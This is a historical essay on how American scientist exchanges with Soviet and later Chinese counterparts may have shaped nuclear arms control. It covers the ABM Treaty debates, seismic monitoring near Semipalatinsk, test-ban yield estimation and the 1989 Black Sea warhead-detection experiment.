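# Cultivating arms control expertise in the Soviet Union and China through scientist exchanges

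## What arms control experts do and why Americans wanted counterparts abroad

Nuclear arms control means limiting the testing, production, deployment or use of nuclear weapons, by agreement or by restraint, and checking that states keep to the limits. From the 1950s, American scientists looked for colleagues in the Soviet Union, and later in China, to discuss these limits with in technical detail. Private American foundations and universities paid for much of this contact, which included large conferences, closed seminars and, later, fellowships that brought foreign researchers to American institutes for months or years. The organisers wanted experts on the other side who could advise their own governments, and many also hoped that the advice would change policy. Whether it did is still disputed, and the first disputed case is the 1972 US–Soviet treaty on missile defence.

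### The problem of the hidden test

Arms control experts spend much of their time on verification, which means checking, by technical means or on the spot, that a state is keeping an agreement. For example, they study whether a state could explode a nuclear device underground without anybody noticing. Seismometers thousands of kilometres away can record the waves from an explosion, but earthquakes also produce waves, and a state that wanted to cheat could muffle the shock by firing a small device inside a large cavity. Experts have to estimate how small an explosion a given network of stations can detect, how often analysts would mistake an earthquake for a test, and whether inspectors need to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. They also have to judge whether a test small enough to escape notice would give the cheater any military advantage, which is only partly a technical question.

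Specialists from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took up this problem in Geneva in 1958. In *Controlled Exchanges*, a history of American and Chinese scientists' contacts on nuclear arms, Wang (2019) recounts that they agreed on a scheme for policing a test ban, which diplomats were to turn into a treaty. New test data soon exposed loopholes in the scheme. In 1959 the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky led the American side in talks on detecting tests in space, and he came away convinced that trying to separate science from politics had failed. Whenever the two delegations disagreed, the Soviet scientists thought verification was easier than the Americans did, and each side's view suited its government. By July 1960 the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Eisenhower had set up after Sputnik, was telling him that a test ban required "a purely political decision".

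Historians generally credit the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 to a change of outlook in Kennedy and Khrushchev after the Cuban Missile Crisis, not to any technical advance. Experts played a narrower part. Panofsky believed that the treaty's ban on tests in outer space depended heavily on the 1959 talks, and Wang adds that scientific advice helped dispel what Kennedy called "vague fears" about the risks of a ban. The treaty still allowed underground tests, for which a ban would have been hard to verify.

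A history of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency held by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025) describes a proposal, made soon after Khrushchev's fall in 1964, to try again for a complete ban on nuclear tests and to relax American demands on verification. The case for it was partly that intelligence collection and seismology were improving, and partly that Washington should reconsider how much an undetected violation would alter the military balance. Seismologists can say how well their instruments work, but the governments on both sides of a treaty must judge how much cheating they can tolerate.

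Americans wanted counterparts abroad partly because, although an American scientist could explain the limits of detection to the White House, someone the Kremlin trusted had to explain them in Moscow. The idea was older than the test ban. A 1946 US government report, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped to draft, had argued that international control of atomic energy presupposed "an international community of knowledge". Americans also had their national interest in mind. When Eisenhower's science advisers recommended a test ban in 1958, they argued partly that it would preserve an American lead in weapons design.

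### Official talks, unofficial talks and the people in them

Practitioners classify such contacts by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments, Track 1.5 talks include officials acting in a private capacity alongside outside experts, and Track II talks include only non-officials. *Committee on International Security and Arms Control*, a National Academies description of the committee of that name (CISAC), which the US National Academy of Sciences founded in 1980, applies the term Track II to CISAC's dialogues with Russia, China and India.

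The participants come from wider networks that political scientists call epistemic communities. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) uses the term for a network of people with recognised competence in some field who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Adler argues that American strategists and scientists formed such a community around nuclear arms control. They developed the theory at home, the US government selected it as its basis for negotiation, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union and into the 1972 treaty. In this account, the community is national, has several factions, and needs a government to choose its ideas before they spread abroad.

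American scientists were more independent of their government than their counterparts abroad. They could advise the president, quarrel with him, leave, and continue their work with private money. When government scientists opposed Nixon's plans for missile defence, he announced that "science people" should "stay out of politics", and in 1973 he dissolved their advisory committee. Several of them continued their arms control work through the National Academy and other private bodies. Panofsky, who later chaired CISAC, told Chinese weapons scientists in 1988 that its budget came entirely from private foundations and the Academy's general funds. He also criticised American nuclear doctrine at that meeting, but Wang notes that none of the Chinese present directly questioned any aspect of Chinese policy.

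Americans' freedom to dissent had limits. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in the 1950s after opposing an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. But Soviet dissenters risked much harsher punishment. After Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, condemned the invasion of Afghanistan, the authorities sent him to the closed city of Gorky, where he spent seven years, according to Physics Today. Soviet and Chinese weapons scientists worked for the state, as did every member of the Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control (CSGAC), which Beijing set up in 1991 as CISAC's counterpart. These experts often spoke abroad as sanctioned spokespersons, with official approval and within official positions, whatever they thought in private.

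### Pugwash, Dartmouth and the Doty group

The oldest lasting channel was named after Pugwash, the Nova Scotia village where scientists from both blocs met in 1957 in response to an appeal by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein. The American Physical Society (1996) credits the dialogue that followed with making the first limits on the arms race credible, including the treaties of 1963 and 1972. But in December 1967 the Soviet geochemist Aleksandr Vinogradov, a participant, complained to American colleagues that governments had not carried out a single Pugwash proposal.

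The Dartmouth conferences began at Dartmouth College in 1960 and then alternated between the United States and the Soviet Union. At the sixth, in Kiev, Frank Church and Mark Hatfield became the first US senators to take part, and James Gavin, a retired general, chaired the American group. Panofsky later said that Pugwash and Dartmouth also aimed to influence public opinion, while CISAC issued no communiqués and reported only to governments.

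Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, ran the group whose US–Soviet meetings matter most for the 1972 treaty. The Ford Foundation began funding it in 1963, according to *RG XXI-B*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' guide to the group's archive. The first meeting was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964, and the last was in Moscow in August 1975. Members called the group the Soviet-American Disarmament Study, but its formal name was the Committee on International Studies of Arms Control. The National Academy's later committee, on which Doty was serving in 1988, was a separate body with the same initials, CISAC. Doty also led a separate circle of scientists, including Panofsky, who informally advised Henry Kissinger while he negotiated with Moscow.

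*Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow*, a list compiled by the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute, shows how loosely the term Track II can be used. Seven Americans came, most of them professors, though Kissinger was then a White House consultant and others had advised presidents. The Americans met with members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. One of these members, Aleksandr Shchukin, was also a lieutenant general and deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons development. A colonel general of the General Staff who handled disarmament matters, another senior official from the commission and a KGB colonel attended but only listened.

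### Did the talks produce the 1972 treaty?

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted both countries to very small defences against long-range missiles. It was based on the reasoning that each side deters attack by keeping enough missiles to strike back after being hit. If one side builds a shield, the other fears that its missiles will no longer get through, and adds more missiles, decoys or multiple warheads. Those additions look like preparations for a first strike, so the side with the shield builds more in turn, and both spend heavily without becoming safer.

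On 23 May 1988 Panofsky told a Chinese audience in Beijing that Doty's group had helped to persuade the Soviets that offence and defence "are very much inter-related". The Soviets had previously wanted to limit only offence, he said, and their change of mind made the treaty possible. Panofsky had a motive to present the record of such talks favourably, because he was recommending them to people who had not yet agreed to take part.

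Physics Today's *Arms control physics the new Soviet connection* also credits such conversations with changing Soviet views on missile defences, but dates them to 1964. Two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, then helped persuade their government. In the 1980s a committee of Soviet scientists, whose leaders included the physicists Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, described the American influence in a letter to American colleagues. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* summarises the letter as saying that American physicists had played key roles in convincing senior Soviet physicists that missile defences were futile and counterproductive. This Soviet testimony carries some weight, though the letter dates the change to the late 1960s, whereas Panofsky placed Doty's talks in the 1970s.

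The American minutes of the December 1967 meeting, which the archive has published as *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, complicate the story because they show that the Americans had moved towards the Soviet view that one treaty or set of talks should cover both offence and defence. Vladimir Khvostov, a historian who had advised the Soviet foreign ministry, said he was pleased to hear the Americans discuss the two together, which was new to him, since Soviet proposals had always aimed to reduce both. Millionshchikov recalled that in 1964 the American engineer Jack Ruina had urged a ban on defences alone, and that the Soviet side had rejected it. He now welcomed "a certain shift" in American views. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, acknowledged in a memorandum that Americans had proposed prohibiting defences while the Soviets preferred to limit both kinds of weapon, and that the Americans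 now agreed with the Soviets.

The Soviet scientists still doubted that defences drive the arms race. George Rathjens, an American defence analyst, told them that the United States was developing multiple warheads in response to Soviet missile defence. Anatoly Blagonravov, an aerospace engineer, answered that designers would go on improving missiles whatever the other side did about defence, although he allowed that defences might affect the number of missiles. Shchukin agreed with him and called improving defences perfectly moral. Millionshchikov thought it too early to take the subject to his government, because his superiors would examine him like a student and he did not yet have the answers.

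If the Doty group did win this argument, it probably did so later. The Academy's guide lists only two more bilateral meetings before the treaty was signed in May 1972, one in Moscow in October 1969 and one in Cambridge in September 1970. Members also met at Pugwash conferences and on private visits. But official negotiations on strategic arms opened in November 1969, and from then on Soviet leaders could hear the American case from American diplomats.

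They had heard a version of it before Doty's group first met. Nazarkin (2021), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, quotes the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. Over lunch on 16 January 1964, William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, suggested to him that both countries give up large missile defences, and estimated that such a system would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. Moscow also had a military reason to doubt its own defences, since the system around the capital could cope with only six or seven incoming missiles, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017). A country can also sign a treaty without accepting the theory behind it. The Heritage Foundation's *The Defense and Space Talks* maintains that the Soviets never adopted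 American ideas of deterrence, although the foundation, a conservative think tank, was arguing for an agreement to permit defences.

To settle the matter, a historian would need the reports that Millionshchikov and Artsimovich made at home, evidence of who read them, and the papers of the General Staff and the Military-Industrial Commission from the months in which the Soviet position changed. Panofsky's claim would be stronger if arguments from Doty's meetings appeared in those papers before they appeared in the official negotiations, and weaker if the papers focused on cost and the failings of the Moscow system. The American Academy's archive, which includes cables between Doty and Millionshchikov and minutes of meetings, can supply only the American half of the evidence. Evangelista, who worked in Russian archives and interviewed participants for *Unarmed Forces*, concludes that scientists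 and activists in such networks "at times" played a crucial role in moderating Soviet policy. It is reasonable to conclude from the evidence above that the talks helped. But the reversal that Panofsky described, from limits on offence alone to limits on both offence and defence, does not match what the Soviet participants said in 1967.

### How exchange might work, and the rival explanation

A seminar of scientists could influence a government's decision in four ways. The simplest is teaching. Ruina explained to the Moscow meeting how a thin American missile defence would work and why it could not stop a Soviet attack, and a listener could take that analysis home. Exchange may also create a constituency of people inside the other country who understand arms control, have a professional stake in it and argue for it when no foreigner is present. Artsimovich and Millionshchikov play this role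 in the accounts that credit them with influence.

Scientists could carry messages between governments without changing anyone's mind. On 5 December 1967, three weeks before the Moscow meeting, officials briefed members of Doty's group in Washington. The National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967) record that nearly everyone in the group thought the most useful result would be to bring the Soviets into official talks, for which an American proposal was already waiting. The briefing also covered Soviet weapons whose purpose puzzled American officials. The scientists asked to deliver some American seismic data to the Soviets, but Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, refused. He said the data should first go through official channels, and the scientists could then refer to it when they pressed for more such exchanges.

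Trust is harder to observe. Millionshchikov told the Americans that arms reductions were mainly a matter of confidence, and that the Vietnam War was destroying it. Wiesner replied that no country could responsibly base its security on trust alone. Repeated private meetings may still let experts judge whether a colleague is speaking candidly and suggest an idea without committing anyone to it. The National Academies' *CISAC Security Dialogues* lists modest aims for CISAC: informing policymakers, promoting mutual understanding, offering policy options and laying foundations for cooperation. When a Chinese scientist asked Panofsky in 1988 whether CISAC's advice had influenced government decisions, he said he could not be certain.

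The rival explanation is that states change policy for their own reasons, such as cost, the military balance or a new leader, and then use experts to carry out the change. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, sets out a similar view of the 1980s, in which American policy influenced events in the Soviet Union but the system's internal evolution caused them. Panofsky's experience in Geneva in 1959 also fits this explanation, since the technical opinions there aligned with what each government wanted.

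If exchanges change policy, experts should hold a position before their government does, and their arguments should appear in its internal papers. If the state leads, it should set up or license its expert groups after it has decided to negotiate, and their statements should follow the official line. Even a real change of policy may be adaptation, meaning new tactics for old goals, rather than learning, in which leaders come to believe or want something different. Both explanations can also be true at once, since a leader may decide to negotiate because weapons cost too much, then depend on experts trained through exchanges to work out which limits the country can safely accept.

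## Soviet physicists and their American counterparts, 1981–1991

In June 1981 CISAC, the US National Academy's new arms control committee, held its first talks with a counterpart group from the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The two governments were on bad terms, and the Reagan administration was planning a new generation of missiles accurate enough to destroy much of the Soviet nuclear force. In 1986, American seismologists were taking measurements near the main Soviet nuclear test site. The Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov had arranged this with American colleagues. By then he and another physicist, Roald Sagdeev, were advising the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

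These years offer some of the best evidence that exchanges between scientists can change a government's policy, but most of it comes from the scientists themselves. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who took part in many of the events, wrote or co-wrote nearly all the detailed accounts. In the latest, *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (2026), von Hippel, Sagdeev and Thomas Cochran judge their own work. Where it agrees with von Hippel's earlier articles, it does not independently confirm them.

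### How the Americans met Gorbachev's future advisers

Velikhov worked on nuclear fusion and high-powered lasers, and was a vice president of the Soviet Academy. Around 1980 he helped the Communist Party's Central Committee review a Soviet proposal to put missile interceptors in orbit, which the committee rejected as too costly and vulnerable. According to *An appreciation*, a posthumous tribute by von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025), he became chairman of the group that met with CISAC in 1982.

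In early 1983 he discussed a ban on antisatellite weapons with Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist on the American committee. That August the Soviet government announced that it would stop testing such weapons and submitted a draft treaty to the United Nations. Von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics* (1989), credits the CISAC talks with helping to persuade the government. He adds that the Soviet draft drew considerably on a model treaty that Garwin had written with Kurt Gottfried of Cornell. If he is right, the talks had some effect on Soviet policy two years before Gorbachev came to power.

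Contact widened after March 1983, when Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for missile defences in space. Velikhov responded by founding the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. He told von Hippel that he wanted to educate a new generation of Soviet scientists, himself included, about arms control. He also wanted to reopen the old argument over missile defence, this time with Soviet scientists trying to convince Washington. Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet Academy's Space Research Institute, was one of his deputies and later succeeded him as chairman. The other deputies were Sergei Kapitsa, a physicist with a popular television programme, and Andrei Kokoshin, an engineer turned military historian.

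The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) was the only American group to reply directly to the committee's open letter asking whether American scientists still opposed missile defence. Veterans of the wartime atomic bomb project had founded the small organisation in 1945, and von Hippel was its chairman. The FAS had joined a partial boycott of Soviet science, mainly over the treatment of Andrei Sakharov, but it accepted Velikhov's invitation and sent four people in November 1983. The interview *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019) describes the visitors' worry that their hosts would use them for propaganda. After the first day of meetings, von Hippel decided that he and Velikhov were trying to solve the same problem.

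The American scientists in the FAS group chose their Soviet partners well, but they also had a good deal of luck. Velikhov accompanied Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984. The group learned that Velikhov and Sagdeev were advising Gorbachev only after he took power in March 1985. Von Hippel recalled that the group had never heard of Gorbachev and had merely hoped that the Soviet scientists were influential.

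### Seismic stations near Semipalatinsk

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, and some officials suggested that the Soviets might be cheating with small explosions. That autumn, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov told von Hippel that the Soviet government might let an outside group check. Soviet governments had resisted foreign inspectors for decades. In the test ban negotiations of the early 1960s, Khrushchev would accept no more than three inspections a year, and Kennedy wanted at least five.

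Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had a similar idea. In early 1986 he wrote to Reagan and Gorbachev to ask whether private groups could set up seismic stations in both countries. The Soviet foreign ministry found the proposal unacceptable. Cochran was ready to give up, but Jeremy Stone, who ran the FAS, suggested going through the Soviet Academy instead. At a meeting in Virginia that March, a Soviet delegation led by Sagdeev liked the plan.

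In May 1986 Velikhov and von Hippel held a workshop in Moscow for three possible partners. An international group of parliamentarians could not take part unless Washington joined the moratorium. Jack Evernden, a seismologist at the US Geological Survey, needed the American government's support, which he was unlikely to get. The NRDC needed only money and seismologists. It soon raised $1 million from American foundations, and Charles Archambeau of the University of Colorado, whom the parliamentarians had originally recruited, agreed to find the scientists.

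Velikhov signed the agreement after spending a weekend consulting colleagues and seeking government approval. But he later told von Hippel that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, discussed the project only after the Americans had arrived. Hardliners objected strongly, and Gorbachev afterwards suggested to Velikhov that they not proceed. By his own account, Velikhov answered, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." If the story is accurate, any approval he obtained in May did not come from the full Politburo, and he took a considerable political risk.

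The plan was for three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan and three around the American site in Nevada. The team reached Kazakhstan on 9 July 1986 and began with portable seismometers on a granite outcrop. In 1989 von Hippel gave the first station's distance from the test site as 100 kilometres, but in later accounts he gave it as about 200. The seismologists later put permanent instruments in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. They chose seismometers that could record higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally study, because these frequencies help distinguish explosions from earthquakes.

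Von Hippel explained the reason to Gorbachev in Moscow that July, using a Norwegian recording from 1979. An earthquake near the Aleutian Islands hid everything else at 1.2 to 3.2 hertz, but its signal was much weaker at 3.2 to 5.2 hertz, where an explosion of about half a kiloton in Kazakhstan stood out. (Von Hippel called the explosion chemical in a 2013 article but nuclear in his 2019 and 2026 accounts.) The recording countered the argument by American opponents of a test ban that the Soviets could wait for an earthquake and test a weapon under cover of it.

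The first records from Kazakhstan showed earthquakes and no nuclear tests. Recording began in July 1986, eleven months into the Soviet moratorium, so the records could not show whether the Soviets had tested in secret before then. The teams also set off chemical explosions of known size to study how well the local rock carried seismic waves. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) lists three joint shots from September 1987. Two 9-ton charges each produced a magnitude of about 3.1. A 20-ton charge that blew out produced only 2.7, so the size of a signal also depends on how well the ground contains the blast. Soviet seismologists went to Nevada in 1988.

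### Converting magnitude into kilotons

Seismologists were also arguing about whether Moscow had broken the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Neither the Soviet Union nor the United States had ratified the treaty, but both said they were observing it. To check compliance, an analyst has to detect an event, identify it as an explosion and estimate its yield. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties* calls the first two steps easy for a 150-kiloton limit and the third "remarkably contentious".

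Analysts estimate yield with a formula of this form:

m = a + b log Y

Here m is the magnitude of the compressional waves (P waves) that the explosion sends through the Earth, Y is the yield in kilotons, and log is the logarithm to base 10. The constants a and b come from explosions whose yield is known, and they vary from place to place. Khalturin and colleagues give these constants for well-contained nuclear explosions:

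- Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y
- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Suppose the Soviets explode a device of exactly 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude is 4.45 + (0.75 × 2.176), or 6.08. An American analyst who uses the Nevada constants will subtract 3.92 from 6.08 and divide by 0.81 to get about 2.67, the logarithm of roughly 465 kilotons. A test at the limit therefore appears to be about three times the limit.

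The error comes from geology. The Earth's crust and upper mantle beneath Nevada are hot and tectonically active, and they absorb more of a P wave's energy than the older, more stable rock beneath Semipalatinsk. The same explosion therefore looks weaker in Nevada. Analysts can correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, called the magnitude bias, before they use the Nevada formula. The size of the correction matters a great deal:

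| How the analyst treats a magnitude of 6.08 | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| Semipalatinsk constants | 150 kilotons |
| Nevada constants, no correction | about 465 kilotons |
| Nevada constants, after subtracting 0.2 | about 265 kilotons |
| Nevada constants, after subtracting 0.45 | about 130 kilotons |

Evernden and Marsh (1987) wrote in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* that the US government adopted a correction of 0.2 in 1977, though studies at the time already supported at least 0.40. They put the true figure for Semipalatinsk at about 0.45 and blamed the smaller official correction for the Reagan administration's charges of Soviet cheating. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, however, called any such adjustment "at best an educated guess" and argued that the pattern of tests in eastern Kazakhstan strongly suggested violations.

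Even with the larger correction, a few Soviet tests came out slightly above the 150-kiloton limit. Evernden and Marsh calculated yields of about 155 to 195 kilotons for the five largest, but thought details of the rock or the formula probably explained the excess. They added that testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150 would bring no technical advantage. With the Semipalatinsk constants, an error of only 0.1 in the magnitude changes a calculated yield of 150 kilotons to about 205 or 110.

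Evernden and Marsh relied partly on surface waves. Howe, Ekström and Richards (2020) later reported in *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* that an explosion's depth significantly changes its surface waves, making yield estimates based on them less reliable. But their P-wave formula closely fits the yields that Russia announced in the early 1990s. Analysts could therefore get good estimates from P waves once they had constants for the right site.

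The NRDC stations did little to expose the error, since American seismologists had found the bias by other means in the early 1970s. Evernden and Marsh did hope that the team in Kazakhstan would record distant earthquakes from close to the test site, which would have measured the bias directly. In November 1987 the governments reopened talks on verifying the treaty, and on 1 June 1990 Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification rules, as the Senate Intelligence Committee records. Van der Vink and Christopher Paine contend that opponents of a test ban had exaggerated the technical uncertainties so that testing could continue. Paine had himself campaigned for the ban, and had attended the Moscow workshop as a congressional aide.

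### A warhead on a Soviet cruiser

The second experiment followed a mistake by Velikhov. In the START negotiations on strategic arms, Soviet negotiators wanted to limit nuclear cruise missiles launched from ships, which could reach Moscow from the seas around Europe. American negotiators objected that inspectors could not tell these missiles from conventional ones. Valeri Barsukov, director of a Soviet geochemistry institute, then told Velikhov that he could detect a warhead from kilometres away. Velikhov passed the claim on without checking it, and in December 1987 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union could find nuclear weapons on ships without boarding them.

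Sagdeev thought Gorbachev's statement was nonsense and proposed a joint study with the FAS. In February 1988 the Soviet committee brought to a workshop in Florida a paper that found no technical basis for the statement. The scientists were willing to contradict their leader in front of foreigners, which official spokespersons rarely do. Three months later Sagdeev signed a joint proposal to ban nuclear reactors in Earth orbit, although the Soviet Union used them to power satellites that tracked American ships. The official Soviet news agency soon carried an article defending the reactors.

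Cochran suggested testing detectors on a real warhead. Gorbachev agreed, over the objections of Yulii Khariton, the head of the laboratory that had designed the first Soviet atomic bombs. On 5 July 1989, American and Soviet scientists met the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea off Yalta, carrying a nuclear-armed cruise missile in one of the launch tubes on its deck.

The Americans looked for gamma rays, whose energies show which isotopes are present. They placed a detector made of very pure germanium on the tube directly above the warhead and recorded for about 20 minutes in total. Although the rays had to pass through about 8 centimetres of steel, the detector picked up uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the main explosive materials in a warhead. It also found traces showing that some of the uranium had been in a reactor.

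A team from Moscow's Kurchatov Institute looked for neutrons, which plutonium-240 emits and which pass through matter more easily than gamma rays. Its helicopter carried counters with a total area of 2.5 square metres. At 30 metres from the ship, the signal was eight standard deviations above the background, and the team could still detect the warhead at 70 metres, where it counted about one neutron per second. Barsukov's institute used a gamma-ray detector on a landing ship that sailed alongside the cruiser, but it failed to detect the warhead.

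The conditions were easy, since the launcher was exposed and unshielded, the Americans knew exactly where the warhead was, and the Soviet teams had rehearsed for days. The Americans' method was also too intrusive for routine inspections. Khariton had feared that it would reveal the weapon's design, and weapon designers at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California later found a design that matched the measurements fairly well. Von Hippel doubts that this harmed Soviet security.

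The experiment did not persuade Washington to include the missiles in START. American officials had also argued that a country could secretly build and store such small missiles, which a test on one ship could not disprove. The US Navy opposed any inspection of its ships. In 1990 the two sides settled for a political promise to deploy no more than 880 each and to exchange figures once a year.

### What changed in Moscow and Washington

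Gorbachev's moratorium began almost a year before the seismic project, so the project cannot have caused it, though it may have helped to prolong it. Velikhov organised the July 1986 conference, where von Hippel spoke, to show Soviet leaders that the world was paying attention, and *Pravda* put the meeting with Gorbachev on its front page. But Gorbachev allowed testing to resume in February 1987.

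The project had a clearer effect in Congress. On 8 August 1986 Representative Edward Markey displayed the first seismogram from Kazakhstan in the House, which voted for a one-year halt to American tests above 1 kiloton as long as the Soviets did not test. Colonel Ed Nawrocki, who worked for Assistant Secretary of Defense Richard Perle, later said that the administration had made verification its main public objection to a test ban, and that the NRDC was undermining that objection.

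American testing continued for another six years, until Congress forced a halt in 1992. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Russia was not testing. The seismic stations had weakened one argument against a ban, but they probably mattered less to the final vote than the end of the Cold War. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996.

Velikhov and his colleagues have a stronger claim to have influenced the Soviet response to SDI. In 1983 Velikhov led a critical review of Soviet plans for laser defences, and in 1984 Sagdeev and Kokoshin recommended an "asymmetric response", in which the Soviet Union would rely on decoys and other, much cheaper countermeasures rather than build a similar system. Garwin had helped the Soviet scientists understand the weaknesses of the American designs. In September 1985 Gorbachev told *Time* magazine that missile defence was "sheer fantasy",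 and over the next two years he phased out most of the programmes he had inherited, according to Physics Today.

The scientists gave their advice before the decision, and Gorbachev followed it, roughly as one would expect if experts influenced policy. However, the Central Committee had rejected defences in orbit before most of these exchanges took place, and Velikhov already knew a great deal about lasers. The Americans probably strengthened a case that Soviet scientists could have made without them.

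Gorbachev still refused to make deep cuts in nuclear weapons unless the United States limited SDI, and his October 1986 summit with Reagan at Reykjavik failed over this. The following February Sakharov, newly back from exile, argued at a Moscow forum that the Soviets should drop the condition because SDI would fail anyway. The Arms Control Association's *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* describes Stone making the same argument at Sakharov's apartment shortly before the forum. The KGB secretly recorded the conversation, and its transcript shows Sakharov replying that he already planned to say this, which suggests that he did not get the idea from Stone.

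The head of the KGB sent the transcript to Gorbachev. Someone, presumably Gorbachev, underlined mostly facts about the balance of forces, which suggests that he wanted information as much as advice. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev also urged him that month to separate the two issues. Congress had restricted SDI to research, so the programme looked less threatening. Gorbachev soon dropped the condition, and in December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles.

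Velikhov proposed admitting foreigners for inspection. The Americans then gave him a specific project, with money, equipment and people ready to travel, so that he could act before the hardliners stopped him. Von Hippel wrote in 1989 that, before Moscow signed the INF Treaty, the stations had shown that it was willing to accept monitoring on its own soil. He was right, but this does not prove that the treaty's inspection rules depended on the stations.

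Velikhov used the same approach at other secret sites. In 1987 he took members of Congress and journalists to a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which the US government said violated the 1972 treaty on missile defence. The visitors judged it unsuitable for guiding interceptors. But the radar still violated the treaty, as the Soviet foreign minister admitted two years later, because it stood farther inland than the treaty allowed for an early-warning radar. In 1989 Velikhov let visitors into a laser site in Kazakhstan that the Pentagon had portrayed as part of a Soviet version of SDI. They found a 20-kilowatt laser and some much weaker ones. The United States was then testing a laser of about a megawatt.

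### Why Gorbachev could act on the advice

Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, attributes the success of these networks to the structure of the Soviet state. A centralised government gives outsiders little access, but if they persuade the leader, he can act quickly because no legislature or independent press can block him. Evangelista concludes that scientists and other disarmament campaigners had considerable success in the 1980s, particularly on nuclear testing and missile defence. As the Soviet system opened up after 1989, they could speak more freely but had less effect on policy.

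Much of the record fits the view that Soviet scientists' influence depended on the country's leader. The NRDC got from a workshop in Moscow to a test site in Kazakhstan in about two months, while supporters of a test moratorium in Washington took six years to get from a House vote to a law. Gorbachev lent the scientists a warship over the objections of his most senior weapon designer. But when Sakharov tried to persuade Khrushchev to reduce a series of large atmospheric nuclear tests in 1958, Khrushchev refused, and Sakharov had no one else to appeal to.

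At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, the MIT physicist Thomas Neff suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, that uranium from surplus warheads could become fuel for power stations. Under the resulting deal, Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium between 1993 and 2013 and earned about $17 billion. Few ideas in this history can be traced so clearly from a private conversation to government policy, and this one succeeded even though central control had already weakened. But unlike most arms control proposals, it offered a nearly bankrupt state a great deal of money.

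Others give the credit to Reagan. Herbert Abrams of Stanford, who reviewed Evangelista's book favourably in 2001, describes the conservative view that American military spending and SDI pushed the Soviet Union towards bankruptcy and left Gorbachev little choice. Gorbachev's decision not to build a system to compete with SDI fits poorly with this view. American pressure may still have mattered in other ways, since the Soviet Union was already paying for a very large army and nuclear arsenal.

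A related explanation is economic. In *Economic Reform and Military Technology in Soviet Security Policy*, Evangelista describes a common Western suspicion at the time that Gorbachev wanted only a "breathing space" to revive the economy before competing again. In the terms used earlier, this would be adaptation, not learning. *New political thinking reassessed* (2010) notes that the few theoretical studies of Gorbachev's foreign policy tended to treat his new ideas as a justification for changes that the economy had forced on him.

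Economic strain can explain why Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons, but not why he invited foreign seismologists to a test site, which saved no money, or how he knew that cheap countermeasures could defeat SDI. He needed technical advice for that, and he had advisers who had discussed the subject with Americans for years. But the change of leader made a larger difference than the advisers did, because the same advisers were available before Gorbachev took office in March 1985, and the only Soviet decision von Hippel credits to them from that time is the halt to antisatellite tests.

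Von Hippel and his co-authors largely agree. In 2026 they credited Gorbachev with ending the Cold War and making the large cuts in nuclear weapons possible, and said that they and many others "helped facilitate" the cuts. Von Hippel has also described how Soviet reformers used him. In February 1987 he rode with Kokoshin to the Kremlin, where von Hippel was to address Gorbachev. Kokoshin, who favoured reorganising armies so that they could defend but not invade, made sure that von Hippel's speech included the idea. That October von Hippel and three West European experts proposed it in a letter to Gorbachev, who replied that it was very close to his own thinking. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe.

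In this case the West Europeans had developed the idea and Soviet experts had adopted it. Von Hippel's main contribution was to repeat it to Gorbachev as a foreigner with an impressive title, chairman of the Federation of American Scientists. He guessed that the Soviet scientists liked the title because it made him sound as though he spoke for all American scientists.

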